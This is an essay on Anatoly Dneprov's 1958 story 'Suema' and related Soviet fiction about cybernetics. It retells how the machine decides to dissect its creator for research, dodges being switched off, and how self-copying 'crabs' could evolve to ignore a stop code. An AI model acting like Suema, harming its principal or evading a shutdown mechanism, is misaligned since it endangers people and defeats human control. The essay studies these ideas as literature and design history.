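# Anatoly Dneprov's story "Suema" (1958) and its self-improving machine

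## The plot and how the machine is built

"Suema" (Russian "Суэма") is a 1958 science-fiction story by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov. The title is short for "self-improving electronic machine" and is also the name of the machine in the story. An engineer builds the machine, which learns from what it reads and sees, then teaches it to talk and gives it wheels and hands. One night he wakes to find it standing over him with a scalpel, ready to open his skull and find out how his brain works.

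Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975). In a blurb for English readers, his Moscow publisher called him a distinguished physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and said his favourite subject was cybernetics. The blurb appears on the page for *The Heart of the Serpent* at Hardcover, a book-listing site. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and in Soviet use the word also covered much of computer science. Russian collections of his stories appeared from 1960, beginning with *The Maxwell Equations*.

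R. Prokofieva translated the story into English for *The Heart of the Serpent*, an anthology published by the Foreign Languages Publishing House in Moscow. Prokofieva rebuilt the acronym from the English words, so English readers know the machine as "Siema". The anthology's date is slightly uncertain. Terra and Philmus (1991), in *Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation*, give 1960, while Open Library's record for *The heart of the serpent* has 1961. They probably differ because the book itself seems to carry no date, judging by a bookseller's description of one copy (Keel Row Books, *The Heart of the Serpent*).

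In 1962 Collier Books of New York reissued the same five stories as *More Soviet Science Fiction*, by Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues, with an introduction by Isaac Asimov, a well-known writer of robot stories. Asimov recognised the plot as the Frankenstein motif, in which a creature turns on its creator, and called it "terribly old-hat" in American science fiction. But he was struck that the usual moral, that some things are not fit for man to meddle with, was missing.

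### The plot

A writer has a compartment to himself on a night train to the Black Sea coast. The conductor puts in a second passenger, a man of about forty in creased striped pyjamas, who has missed his own train. He had stepped out for air at a station, sat down on a bench to prove to himself that "she was wrong", and looked up to find the train gone. The writer assumes a quarrel with a woman. (The misunderstanding comes more naturally in Russian, where the word for "machine" is feminine and takes "she" as a matter of course.)

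The stranger, who turns out to be the engineer, first lectures on codes. He argues that words are signals, and that what matters about a signal is the response it triggers. A man will pull his hand back from a hot iron if somebody shouts "It's hot!", and he would do the same at a shout of "nought" if he had learned that code as thoroughly as the words. So noughts and ones could replace all language without loss. He adds that nerves already send messages to the brain in that form. The writer calls this nonsense, and the engineer, much excited, asks for a cigarette and tells his story.

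The plot begins with the inventor's illness. During the war, a German air raid on the radar station he commanded left him with concussion. Years later, while he is designing a new magnetic memory for translation machines, his own memory begins to fail. When he wants a pencil, he cannot remember the word and asks his assistant for "the thing you write with", so she brings a pen. Colleagues send him to hospital, where a neuropathologist named Zalessky treats him for about three months. Zalessky prescribes sleeping pills, explaining that the body repairs the nervous system's broken "communication lines" during sleep, and compares the patient's nerves to a damaged radio installation.

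The radio engineer keeps thinking about the comparison. He asks for something to read, and Zalessky brings him Ivan Pavlov's lectures on the cerebral hemispheres. Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, studied how animals learn and called the brain processes behind learning and behaviour "higher nervous activity". The engineer also reads about a biophysicist who cut a frog's optic nerve, attached the ends to an oscillograph and shone a bright light at the eye. The instrument recorded a rapid series of electrical impulses, much like those in a computer. The engineer concludes that brains and computers work in similar ways, with one large difference: a brain gains from experience, while a computer's memory gains only what people put into it. He decides to build a machine without that defect.

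He retires on a disability pension, earns a little extra by translating scientific articles, and builds Suema at home without telling anyone. He teaches her as he would a child, starting with "Say Mama," which she repeats. Then she repeats whole pages, reads aloud, and answers questions. Before long she knows nearly all European languages and a good deal of physics, biology and medicine, and he enjoys her company.

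Then she becomes rude and tells him not to talk nonsense. When he objects, she replies that he is the rude one, since he addresses her familiarly although she is a lady and nobody has introduced them. She cites her name and the pitch of her voice, 300 to 2,000 vibrations a second, as evidence that she is a lady. He asks what she knows about new silver and mercury batteries, and she laughs at him for forgetting that she has already told him. When he threatens to disconnect her until morning, she answers that he can do anything he likes with her because she cannot protect herself. He disconnects her and sits up all night wondering what has changed inside her. The next day she is submissive, gives short answers, and admits that she is offended.

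They argue about whether she can think, a question that was also debated in the Soviet Union. She complains that he has given her a memory far better than his own but left her only to read and listen. Human beings gain new knowledge by experiment, she says, and she could do experiments too if she had organs for moving and touching. He has no answer, and after some thought he fits her with three rubber-tyred wheels, two jointed metal arms with a sense of touch in the fingers, and a movable eye that can switch from an ordinary lens to a microscope.

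When she first sees him properly, she is puzzled, because she had imagined that he was made of condensers and wires like her. She touches his face. She learns to tidy the room, pour tea, cut bread and sharpen pencils with a scalpel. She also starts doing her own research, and his room fills with apparatus. She notices details under the microscope that nobody has reported, compares them with what she has read, and draws conclusions that astonish him. After reading a Victor Hugo novel, she asks what love, fear and pain are. He tells her that these are human emotions and she will never understand them. She replies that he must then have overlooked something in the design.

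The engineer plans to reveal her at a World Electronic Congress and tells her to write the paper she will read there, on the electronic modelling of human higher nervous activity. From about this time, whenever she has no task, she leaves her books and stands by his chair, staring at him. He falls asleep on the couch after dinner and wakes to find her feeling him all over. She explains that she is studying him because she cannot write the paper until she knows exactly how a man is made, and the textbooks leave out the most important part. She has already mapped the electric currents and temperatures on the surface of his body. She found the region over the hindbrain abnormally warm, and she wonders whether he is quite right in the head.

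A few days later he reads her his own article on the subject, and she calls it rubbish. She also tells him that her memory is nearly full and that she has to save the remaining space for what is vitally important to them both. When he says that nothing can be important for her, she reminds him that he convinced her the secret of higher nervous activity was the most important task of the day. He says scientists will be puzzling over it for a long time yet, and she replies that she could solve it with much less trouble.

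The engineer leaves the article with Suema to translate and goes to bed. In the middle of the night, cold metal fingers wake him. Suema says that for the sake of science he will have to go through a few unpleasant hours, and then he will die. She pins him down and explains that she wants to trace the impulses along his nerves and learn how the brain codes its signals. She can finish the paper without him, she says, and the overheating has spread across the left side of his skull, which means he has an incurable disease and will soon be of no use to anybody. Nobody in the story confirms this diagnosis, though a man with his medical history would find it hard to dismiss.

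He catches the first blow in his pillow and runs for the switch. She knocks him down, then discovers that she cannot bend and her arms do not reach the floor. He crawls under the bed. When she strips off the bedclothes and lifts the mattress, he jumps up, grabs the end of the bedstead and hits her with it. The blow bounces off her metal body, but when he aims at her head she slides away and asks in amazement whether he won't be sorry to lose her. She only wants to do what the problem requires. She comes at him again with the scalpel, and he smashes the glass sphere. There is a scream from the loudspeaker, a flash and a smell of burning insulation, and he faints.

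On the train, the engineer says he is tormented by not knowing why she did it. The writer, who knows nothing about machines, remarks that she sounds like a car without brakes, and the engineer eagerly takes up the idea. When the writer wakes the next morning, at Sochi, the compartment is empty. The conductor tells him that people had come to meet the engineer and tried to make him stay, but he collected his bags and boarded a train going the other way, still in his pyjamas, talking about some brakes he had to make.

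### The design

Suema's body is a round metal column as tall as a man, and her head is a glass sphere a metre across. In the original version, before she has wheels and arms, her one eye looks down at a bookrest that turns the pages by itself. She has a microphone on each side of the eye, a loudspeaker below it, and a typewriter at the back. To let her hear, the engineer codes speech by its frequencies, relying on the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's finding that each vocal sound has its own characteristic frequencies, whoever makes it. To let her read, he uses a television tube that scans each letter and turns its image into a distinctive run of impulses. He insists that he chose a female voice on purely technical grounds, because it is purer and easier to reduce to its basic frequencies.

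The sphere is the memory. A thin layer of ferric oxide, a magnetic material, coats the inside of the glass. At the centre is a swivelling turret with several thin rods, each ending in a needle that almost touches the coating. An electrical impulse through the coil on a rod makes the needle magnetise a tiny dot on the surface, and another needle can later read the dot. The design is more or less a disk drive with a spherical recording surface. The engineer boasts that nothing in this memory can be lost or erased, but this also means that Suema can never clear old material to make room for new.

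When Suema reads an unfamiliar text, she records on the sphere only the new words, the new facts and the new "logical patterns or programs", meaning procedures for putting an answer together. This is slightly at odds with her ability to repeat whole pages word for word. She could do both if she stored each word once and afterwards recorded only a reference to it, but the references would also take up room, and Dneprov does not discuss this.

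To answer a question, Suema uses a stored program that sets the order in which the rods pick words from different parts of the sphere. The possible answers then go to an analytical circuit, which releases only the one that is "logically flawless". The engineer mentions no test other than this check for consistency. Suema's own definition of understanding closely matches this arrangement. She says it is everything in her memory that does not contradict the laws of logic known to her.

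Finally, the engineer built in tens of thousands of spare circuits, which are meant to start working automatically as the machine develops. He does not explain what brings a spare circuit into use or what decides its function. This is the vaguest part of the design, and unfortunately the story relies heavily on it to explain Suema's unexpected behaviour. After the quarrel over the batteries, the engineer asks what new circuits have evolved in her, but he never finds out.

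"Self-improving" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning in the story. The engineer ties the word to Suema's selective memory. As she adds new information to what she has, her stock of programs grows along with her stock of facts, and spare circuits come into use to handle them. She never redesigns herself, whether by enlarging the sphere, altering the screening circuit or building a part. Her biggest single gain in ability comes from the wheels, arms and microscope, which the engineer adds after she talks him into it. She tells him that when the spare circuits are used up and code covers the whole sphere, she will stop perfecting herself and become "an ordinary limited electronic machine". She comes closest to redesign in her speech with the scalpel, when she claims that she can have the final say in how self-improving machines are made. That would help a successor but would not make more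 room in her own sphere once it was full.

### How much she can remember

The engineer gives two figures for the memory that are not obviously consistent: up to fifty impulses on each square micron of the coating (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and some thirty billion different code signals on the whole surface.

A sphere one metre across has a surface of about 3.14 square metres, or 3.14 trillion square microns. At fifty impulses per square micron, it holds about 157 trillion impulses, or roughly 20 terabytes if each impulse is one bit. That would give each of the thirty billion code signals about 5,000 bits.

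Five thousand bits is a lot for one code signal. A Russian letter needs six bits, so a five-letter word, which the engineer takes as the average, needs thirty, and 5,000 bits would hold more than 160 such words. Perhaps a code signal is something larger, such as an image or a whole program. Or perhaps Dneprov meant one impulse per signal and did not do the multiplication, in which case the thirty billion signals would fit on a patch of glass about two and a half centimetres square. A translation error is also possible, since the numbers come from Prokofieva's English version, as printed by Yefremov and colleagues. The engineer's claim that this memory matches a man's may rest on comparing thirty billion signals with the "several billion" neurones he has read about, which would be a weak argument under any of these interpretations.

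The smaller figure, thirty billion bits, suits the plot better. A book of 100,000 words comes to about three million bits, so ten thousand books would fill that memory, or somewhat more if she skips what she already knows. A machine that reads all day could read that many. Twenty terabytes would hold some fifty million books, and reading alone would not fill it, though pictures from the microscope and endless fine measurements might. By the time she picks up the scalpel, she has almost no memory left, and she has been saving the rest for what she expects to find in the engineer's head.

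## Soviet cybernetics and the argument over thinking machines

"Suema" appeared just after Soviet official opinion had turned in favour of cybernetics. At the start of the 1950s, a writer who compared the brain to a computer risked being accused of spreading American ideology. By the end of the decade, the Academy of Sciences had a council on cybernetics.

### From pseudoscience to official science

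The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed American excitement about "thinking machines". As the magazine *Nautilus* recounts, he scoffed at the capitalists' dream of replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers with obedient robots. According to Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from normal circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. In 1953 a critic writing as "Materialist" attacked the field in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), a leading Soviet journal. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn workers into extensions of the machine.

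The critics did not attack computers themselves, so an engineer could safely build one in 1953, though it was unwise to call it a brain. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) explains that nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defence all required enormous amounts of calculation, and in January 1950 the government secretly ordered two large digital computers. Computer specialists protected this work by presenting it as neutral technology and leaving philosophical questions to the critics.

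The campaign seems to have had little conviction behind it. Peters finds no sign that Stalin knew much about cybernetics and thinks the motive was mostly anti-American. That may be why the official line changed so soon after Stalin's death in March 1953.

The change started with Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer. In 1951 or 1952 (accounts differ) he found Wiener's book in the secret library of a computer design bureau and decided it was serious science. He drafted an article and recruited two better-known mathematicians as co-authors: his former teacher Aleksei Lyapunov, and Sergei Sobolev, who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print it if the Party consented. Party officials accepted that the line on cybernetics had to change but wanted public lectures first, so Kitov and Lyapunov gave them in 1953 and 1954. "The Main Features of Cybernetics"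 came out in 1955. The journal followed it with a supporting article by Ernest Kolman, a Party philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians.

In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch connects the reversal to a change in scientific language. He uses "newspeak" for the political jargon of late Stalinism and "cyberspeak" for the vocabulary of information, feedback and control that challenged it. The 1955 article contains both. After many pages on entropy and feedback, it ends by denouncing capitalists who want ordinary workers to believe that robots can replace them.

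A Russian edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1958, the same year as "Suema". In 1959 the Academy set up its Scientific Council on Cybernetics under the engineer Aksel Berg. A popular pamphlet on cybernetics came out in Moscow that year, followed by an Estonian translation, Grinilev (1960), *Küberneetikast*. By July 1962 Berg had a plan for the council to cover "practically all of Soviet science", according to the encyclopaedia article *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*.

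The article that began the argument was quite cautious about what machines could do. In the English translation published by Flores (2022) in *Soviet Cybernetics*, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov write that machines will no more replace the brain than an excavator replaces hands. They call the capacity for endless self-development the brain's main distinguishing feature and say that no machine will ever fully have it. In Dneprov's story, published three years later, an engineer sets out to build a machine with this capacity.

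The story qualifies this position. Suema tells the engineer that human knowledge has no limits, because each generation passes its discoveries to the next, whereas a machine can go no further than its design allows. But she is comparing one machine with all of humanity, and a machine could also pass its memory on to a successor.

### Why Pavlov mattered

In 1950 a joint session of the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences had made Pavlov's teaching the official line in physiology. Anyone who could describe cybernetics in Pavlov's terms could therefore present it as continuing a Russian, materialist science. Sobolev and his co-authors did this repeatedly. They compared a conditioned reflex to a program that responds more reliably the more often it receives a signal, and "forgets" the response if the signal stops. They also argued that electronic models would let physiologists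 experiment with thought processes instead of only observing the brain, and called this a development of Pavlov's own method.

Pavlov held that animals learn to treat sights and sounds as signals, as a dog does when a bell comes to mean food. He held that humans also have a "second signalling system", speech, in which words are signals of those signals. The 1955 article attributes the difference in kind between human and animal thinking to this second system, then describes a computer's commands and memory addresses as a primitive counterpart to it.

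Dneprov's engineer takes the same approach. On the train he asks the writer whether he has read Pavlov on the second signalling system, and he bases his whole lecture on codes on that idea. He correctly concludes that noughts and ones could replace words. This also follows from information theory, in which any message can be represented as a series of yes-or-no choices. The engineer says that Russian has about 100,000 root words. Seventeen binary digits allow 131,072 combinations, enough to give each root word its own number.

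However, Pavlov's theory also poses a problem for the engineer, because a word can be a signal of signals only for somebody who already has the first signals, which come from seeing and touching things. Suema begins with almost nothing but words. Her anatomy books give her the wrong idea of her maker's body, and when she first looks around the room she says she never pictured things quite like this. In Pavlov's terms, she has acquired the second signalling system before the first. Dneprov does not make this point, but it gives her a good reason to ask for arms, which would let her touch things.

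The engineer's other claim, that nerves carry a code of noughts and ones, is only partly right. A nerve cell either fires or does not, and Sobolev and his co-authors compared it to a relay with two positions, though they warned that their picture was very simplified. But physiologists had known since the 1920s that a stronger stimulus makes a nerve fibre fire more often. This rate carries information and can vary smoothly, whereas a computer of the period read a fixed sequence of noughts and ones. On an oscillograph both signals would look like a rapid series of impulses, and the engineer concludes from this that the codes are the same.

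Many of Pavlov's followers did not welcome cybernetics. Gerovitch (2003), in *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology*, describes a dispute between orthodox Pavlovians and "cybernetic physiologists" that ran through the 1950s and 1960s. He sees it as a clash between two machine metaphors. The Pavlovians compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, while their opponents compared it to a self-correcting device or a computer. Dneprov's engineer also has opponents, who call the electronic reproduction of human thinking unscientific, and he looks forward to seeing their faces when Suema addresses the congress.

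### The real machines

The engineer says that in 1955 Soviet and American designers simultaneously produced machines that translated mathematical articles between English and Russian. This is roughly true of the Soviet machine but overstates the American achievement. Kitov (1956) described both machines in a chapter on the non-arithmetical uses of computers, *Неарифметические применения электронных цифровых машин*.

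The American demonstration took place in New York in January 1954, on an IBM 701 computer. Linguists at Georgetown University and specialists at IBM had spent a year and a half preparing it. The dictionary held 250 Russian words, each with no more than two English equivalents, and the program had six rules of grammar. An operator punched a Russian sentence onto cards, and the machine printed an English translation five to eight seconds later. One result was "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes".

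The rules used code numbers that linguists had attached to the dictionary entries. In one of Kitov's examples, the dictionary gives two meanings for the stem *угол-*, "coal" and "angle". The stem's code makes the program check the code of whatever follows. In a sentence about geometry, the next item is the ending *-а*, whose code selects the second meaning, so the machine prints "angle" without needing any information about coal or geometry.

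The Soviet trials used the BESM computer and a dictionary of 952 English words to translate a passage from a textbook on differential equations into Russian. If a word was not in the dictionary, the program removed an ending such as *-s* or *-ing* and searched again. If that failed, it left the word in English.

The engineer then claims to have helped build a machine that translates Russian texts on any subject into English, French, German and Chinese, far more than either experiment had achieved. Kitov estimated that scientific texts needed a dictionary of about two thousand words, while literature would need several hundred thousand and a separate dictionary of idioms. He also distinguished formal mental work, which follows explicit rules, from creative work, which depends on inspiration and intuition, and he assigned only formal work to machines. Suema reads Balzac and tells her maker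 that his article contains no new ideas, which is well beyond what Kitov had in mind.

In describing Suema's hearing, the engineer cites a machine that "the Americans" built in 1952, which responded only to its designers' voices. He probably means Audrey, a Bell Telephone Laboratories device that recognised the ten spoken digits but worked well only after somebody had adjusted it to the speaker. The engineer thinks he avoids this problem by using Helmholtz's characteristic frequencies, but these also vary between speakers. A child has a shorter vocal tract than a man, so the frequencies are higher, and such differences are one reason Audrey needed adjusting.

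### Can a machine add to knowledge?

In the argument that wins Suema her wheels and arms, the engineer tells her that a machine cannot add anything to the knowledge people have given it. Sobolev and his co-authors had taken the similar view that a computer's ability to "think" comes from the program and data people enter.

Suema replies that it depends on what he means by knowledge. She defines it as "acquaintance with facts that once were unknown". She describes an experiment as asking nature a question, and says the answer may be the expected one or something new. She sees no part of this that only a human could do.

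The engineer's position is hard to defend. Even if the program completely determines a machine's response to each input, the maker cannot predict the output when the input comes from a microscope slide nobody has examined. A machine without instruments can also produce new knowledge. Soviet physicists used computers to calculate missile trajectories because they did not already know them. Mathematicians get credit for discovering theorems that their axioms already contain, and the trajectories were discoveries in the same sense, even if the equations implied them.

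He could have made the better objection that a thermometer registers temperatures nobody knew, yet nobody would say it has knowledge. To do science, Suema also has to choose questions worth asking and work out how the answers bear on everything else she has read. Arms and a microscope do not provide these abilities, and the story assumes she has them. Her argument therefore refutes his claim that no machine could add to knowledge, but it does not show that a machine built like her could do so.

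She also argues that he is as much a machine as she is, "only made from different materials". She defines feeling as receiving signals from the environment and reacting to them, and thinking as putting coded words into logical order without speaking them. She concedes that people are less simple than they seemed to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French physician who wrote *Man a Machine* (1747). The argument was sensitive because "mechanistic" was one of the charges that Gerovitch records against cybernetics in the early 1950s. Dneprov gives it to a machine that later attacks its maker, which may have made it easier to print.

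Even if human beings are machines, as Suema claims, it does not follow that she can think or feel, because machines differ in what they can do. She needs to show that she resembles a human being in the ways that matter, and her definitions are too loose for that, since even a thermostat feels by her definition of feeling. Later, in the translation printed by Yefremov and colleagues, she calls herself a poor machine "because I have no feeling", which contradicts her own definition.

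Suema also changes her mind about the materials that brains and machines are made of. When she criticises the engineer's article on modelling the brain, she asks him whether he has a single condenser in his body, or wires for nerves. By then she no longer believes that his brain works much as she does. If she did, she could study her own circuits and would have no reason to open his skull.

By the time he tells the story on the train, the engineer largely agrees with her. The writer now insists that a machine cannot analyse a problem, and the engineer answers that he used to think so too. He says a machine could store programs for the common types of problem and learn to choose among them, as schoolchildren do in arithmetic. But he is still careful with the word "think", because he is not sure what it means when applied to a machine.

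### "The Game"

Three years after "Suema", Dneprov gave a much more definite answer in *Игра* ("The Game", 1961). Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates (1,500 in the Bulgarian translation) at a congress of young mathematicians to play a mathematical game in a stadium. They sit in rows and pass binary numbers to one another. Each player adds his own number to the one he receives, and the result determines which neighbour gets it next. The game lasts about four hours in the heat, and a student from Saratov feels dizzy and slips away before the end.

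The next day Zarubin asks who understood what they were doing. Nobody did, and nobody knows Portuguese either. He tells them that they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, which says that the greatest results come from small but constant efforts. The last word came out as nonsense because of the student who left. The players had acted as parts of a computer. The Georgian delegation held the program, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar, and the delegation of the Russian Federation held the dictionary. Zarubin concludes that even the best imitation of thinking by a machine is not thinking.

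Zarubin credits the idea for his experiment to "the American mathematician Turing", who supposedly believed that the only way to find out whether a machine thinks is to become the machine. Alan Turing was English, and in his 1950 paper he mentioned this idea as the extreme consequence of a view he was arguing against. A student named Golovin comes closer to Turing's own view when he says that people credit each other with thought out of politeness, and that the only objective evidence of thought is the problems a person can solve.

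Golovin also points out a weakness in the professor's conclusion. The players stood in for neurons, he says, and nobody has ever claimed that a single neuron thinks; thinking takes a great many of them working together. Zarubin asks whether some "machine super-thoughts" were then floating in the air above the stadium, like Hegel's world spirit, and Golovin sits down in embarrassment.

He gave up too early. The Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem retold the story in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) and gave the objection a form that is harder to dismiss. In his version, every person on Earth plays the part of one neuron in Zarubin's brain. None of them would know what the brain was thinking about, but it would not follow that Zarubin has no thoughts. A whole can do things that none of its parts can do, without anything existing apart from those parts. The people in the stadium, for example,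 together translated a sentence that none of them could translate alone.

The objection defeats Zarubin's argument, but his conclusion about the stadium may still be right. If the players' program resembled the ones Kitov described, it looked up words and adjusted their endings, and could not have answered even the simplest question about what the sentence meant. That is a good reason to doubt that the stadium understood Portuguese, regardless of what the individual players knew. The same reason does not apply to Suema, because she can discuss what she reads.

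In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made an argument similar to Zarubin's, in which one man in a room follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The usual reply to Searle is essentially Golovin's.

Dneprov probably agreed with Zarubin in 1961, since he gives the professor the last word and a long ovation. This is only weak evidence of what he believed in 1958, because he may have changed his mind and the two stories are about different questions. "The Game" is about whether imitating thought amounts to thinking, while Suema and the engineer mainly argue about whether a machine can discover anything. Dneprov could consistently have believed that a machine could make discoveries about the brain without thinking in Zarubin's sense, and the engineer's reluctance to use the word "think" would fit that belief. "Suema" is better evidence of his views on discovery, since he lets the machine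 win that argument and then make discoveries of her own.

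## The story's own explanation: a machine without brakes

The attack torments the engineer on the train because he cannot find the logic in it. He designed every detail of Suema, so he thinks of the attack as a conflict with himself. The writer first suggests operator error, since careless handling of factory machines often injures people. The engineer likes the comparison but cannot think of a rule he broke. The writer then compares Suema to a car without brakes, and the engineer exclaims that Pavlov himself said as much.

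This baffles the writer, because as far as he knows Pavlov wrote nothing about cars. The connection is easier to see in Russian, where Pavlov's word for inhibition, *торможение*, is also the ordinary word for braking. Pavlov explained behaviour by two opposed nervous processes. Excitation starts an action, and inhibition restrains it. A dog that has learned that a bell means food gradually stops salivating if the experimenter keeps ringing the bell without feeding it. But after a rest, the bell makes the dog salivate again without further training, so Pavlov concluded that the dog had been holding the reflex back rather than losing it.

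The engineer says that people without inhibitions often commit crimes, and that Suema had none. His mistake was to leave out a system for controlling her actions. With such a system, he could have programmed her to be "completely safe", and he expects to build one soon and without much difficulty.

He moves quickly from a car's brakes, which a driver operates, to inhibition, which works inside the nervous system. Suema had a brake of the first kind, since the engineer could switch her off and had once done so. It didn't work during the attack because she was quicker than he was. She had nothing within her to hold back an action once she had decided on it.

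Suema did have something like a brake on her speech, a circuit that screened her answers. But it tested only for logical flaws, and killing a man to find out how his brain works is not illogical. When the engineer gave her arms, he apparently added no circuit to screen what she did with them. This makes his diagnosis more plausible than it sounds when he gives it on the train. It may also explain why he expects the repair to be easy, since he has already built a filter for her answers and now needs one for her actions.

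### The case for a better design

Engineers have made many dangerous machines safer in this way. On early railways, brakemen applied the brakes by hand, and carriages that broke loose could run away. In the early 1870s George Westinghouse introduced an automatic brake that engages when air pressure falls, so a burst pipe or a broken coupling stops the train. This made railways safer without anyone having to give them up. The train carrying the writer to the Black Sea almost certainly had brakes that worked this way.

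The engineer could say the same about Suema. She was a first model, built by one man at home. Before the attack she had made real discoveries, and he believes he now knows what was wrong with her. If he gave up, he would lose all of this because of one accident in which no human died.

However, designers can only learn from accidents that somebody survives. The engineer lived to diagnose the missing brake because Suema could not bend down, another design fault that a designer might correct in the next model. Westinghouse also knew exactly what his brake should do, while the engineer has not said which actions his should stop.

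### Asimov's reading

Asimov took the ending as evidence of a Soviet attitude to science. In his introduction to the stories by Yefremov and colleagues, he says the story replaces the usual moral about meddling with "The designer must simply improve the design." He quotes the writer's delight at the prospect of a new Suema and comments, "One does not fear the products of science. One loves them!"

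Asimov had previously guessed that Soviet authors would keep to stories about gadgets, because stories about future societies tend to criticise the present one. After reading the new anthology, he decided that they could write about future societies if they assumed that the present course would lead to an ideal one. He found a "reign of love", to a greater or lesser extent, in all five stories. "Suema" does not fit this description very well, since the writer hopes for an invaluable assistant rather than for love, and the engineer has just smashed his previous machine with the end of a bed.

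Asimov's claim that American science fiction always drew the same moral from the Frankenstein plot is also odd. In his own robot stories of the 1940s, he had treated robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards, a view that Dneprov's engineer shares.

Dneprov may have been gently mocking his characters. The man who gets the cheerful last word knows nothing about machines, and the conductor calls the engineer a crackpot. Still, nothing in the closing pages suggests that anyone should stop the engineer from building a second Suema, so Asimov was probably right about the moral.

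He was less sure that the anthology was typical. He admitted that the stories might have been carefully selected, and that checking this would mean reading ordinary Soviet science-fiction magazines. Two other Soviet stories from 1958 allow a small check.

### "Spontaneous Reflex"

The brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who later became the best-known Soviet science-fiction writers, published *Спонтанный рефлекс* ("Spontaneous Reflex") in the magazine *Znanie-sila* in 1958. Its hero is a robot called Urm, short for "Universally Reacting Mechanism". His main drive is to collect new impressions, but at the start he has run out of them, because he knows every line of the room and his Master has gone away. The narrator explains that only humans and some animals can be bored, because boredom requires a nervous system, but says that Urm was bored anyway.

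Urm crosses the room, sniffs the wall and works out how to turn the lock. He spends several minutes opening and closing the door to hear it creak, then goes upstairs. According to SFF Remembrance's review of the English version in the May 1959 *Amazing Stories*, he wanders through what seems to be a nuclear power plant and out into a Siberian snowstorm, frightening people and picking up radiation on the way. A man shoots at him without effect. His makers want to save his valuable brain, so they trap him with construction equipment and switch him off. Nobody dies. They had built him to explore Venus and had not foreseen what his curiosity would lead to on Earth.

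This supports Asimov. The robot has a fault, its makers catch it, and the story does not seem to treat the whole project as a mistake. The reviewer sees the human characters as stand-ins for man's hubris, so the story may keep a trace of the old moral, but its tone is comic.

The opening is also relevant to the engineer's idea of a brake. Urm had gone for a walk without orders once before, and his Master had immobilised him for it. He seems to have learned from this not to walk about while his Master is there. Before he sets off this time, he works out that the Master has been gone for half an hour and is unlikely to return soon.

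### "Crabs on the Island"

Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" is much darker. In the English version, whose opening the site Biblioklept posted in 2019, a military engineer named Cookling lands on a small equatorial island with an assistant, Bud, who narrates. They leave heaps of iron, copper and zinc around the island and then unpack a metal crab weighing less than ten pounds.

In the full story, which appeared in Bulgarian as *Раци плъзват из острова*, Cookling wants to release the crabs in an enemy country, where they will eat its tanks, guns and aircraft. Each crab runs on sunlight, cuts up metal with an electric arc and assembles copies of itself on a small platform under its body. There are eight crabs by the end of the first full day, and Cookling expects the number to multiply by eight every day. He says there will be more than ten million after ten days, but at that rate there would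 be about a billion.

Bud objects that the crabs will then crawl home and eat their own side's metal. Cookling replies that they could carry a code, and anyone who knew it could stop them when they arrived. He calls this a separate question and returns to his dinner. The code is the brake from "Suema", and Cookling has thought of it in advance. But he never uses a code on the island, even when the crabs are chasing him, so presumably he never built one in.

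Cookling tries to improve the crabs by natural selection. Each new crab is a copy of a copy, so small differences build up, and he expects the best designs to win once the metal runs out and the crabs start eating one another. To start the fighting, he throws them some cobalt, which makes them aggressive. Small, fast crabs without batteries do well until sunset, when they stop moving and larger ones eat them. The crabs get bigger and slower, which disappoints Cookling because large, slow crabs are no use for sabotage. Then they begin to chase him and ignore Bud. A crab taller than a man lifts Cookling by the neck, and Bud realises too late that it is after his metal teeth. Bud smashes the mirror that collects the crab's sunlight, but an electric arc jumps to Cookling's head and kills him.

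Even a working stop code might not have helped for long. If a copying error produced a crab that ignored the code, the signal would stop all its competitors and leave it free to multiply. Repeated use of the code would therefore select for crabs that ignore it. Suema does not have this problem because she makes no copies of herself, but it would matter if she ever designed her successors.

This story does make the reader fear the products of science, but Dneprov puts most of the blame on the purpose the crabs were built for. Cookling works for an admiralty, and all the names are English. As Bud lies starving on the beach, he thinks that clever people waste their minds on harming others, and that crabs with a properly improved design could have mined metal. When the captain who rescues him asks whether to load the giant crab onto the ship, Bud says there is no need for now.

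Even here, Dneprov still trusts better design, though only for machines with a decent purpose. Asimov's remark about loving the products of science applies to Urm and perhaps to Suema, but not to the crabs. Three stories by two sets of authors are too few to establish a national attitude, but they suggest that Asimov was about half right.

### What should the brake stop?

The engineer says he will inhibit Suema but doesn't specify what he will inhibit her from doing. Asimov had proposed an answer for his own robots in the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The Bulgarian writer Nikola Kesarovski quotes these laws at the beginning of *Петият закон на роботиката* ("The Fifth Law of Robotics").

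The first law seems to forbid the operation, and because it outranks obedience, Suema could not excuse herself by saying that the engineer had set her the problem. But she could appeal to the clause about inaction. She says that future generations will be grateful for what she learns. If her research would save patients, then leaving the engineer's skull closed would allow them to come to harm, and the law has no rule for weighing one injury against another. The law also makes surgery difficult, since a surgeon has to injure people to help them. Asimov based many of his plots on conflicts of this kind.

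Forbidding Suema to cut anybody without permission would have protected the engineer that night, and a simple rule like this is enough for a machine that tidies a room and sharpens pencils. It is not enough for the machines the writer imagines as he falls asleep, rows of Suemas operating trains, aircraft and perhaps spaceships. A machine that drives a train has to choose between risks to different people, and a simple prohibition does not tell it how. The engineer can reasonably hope to make Suema safer, but not completely safe.

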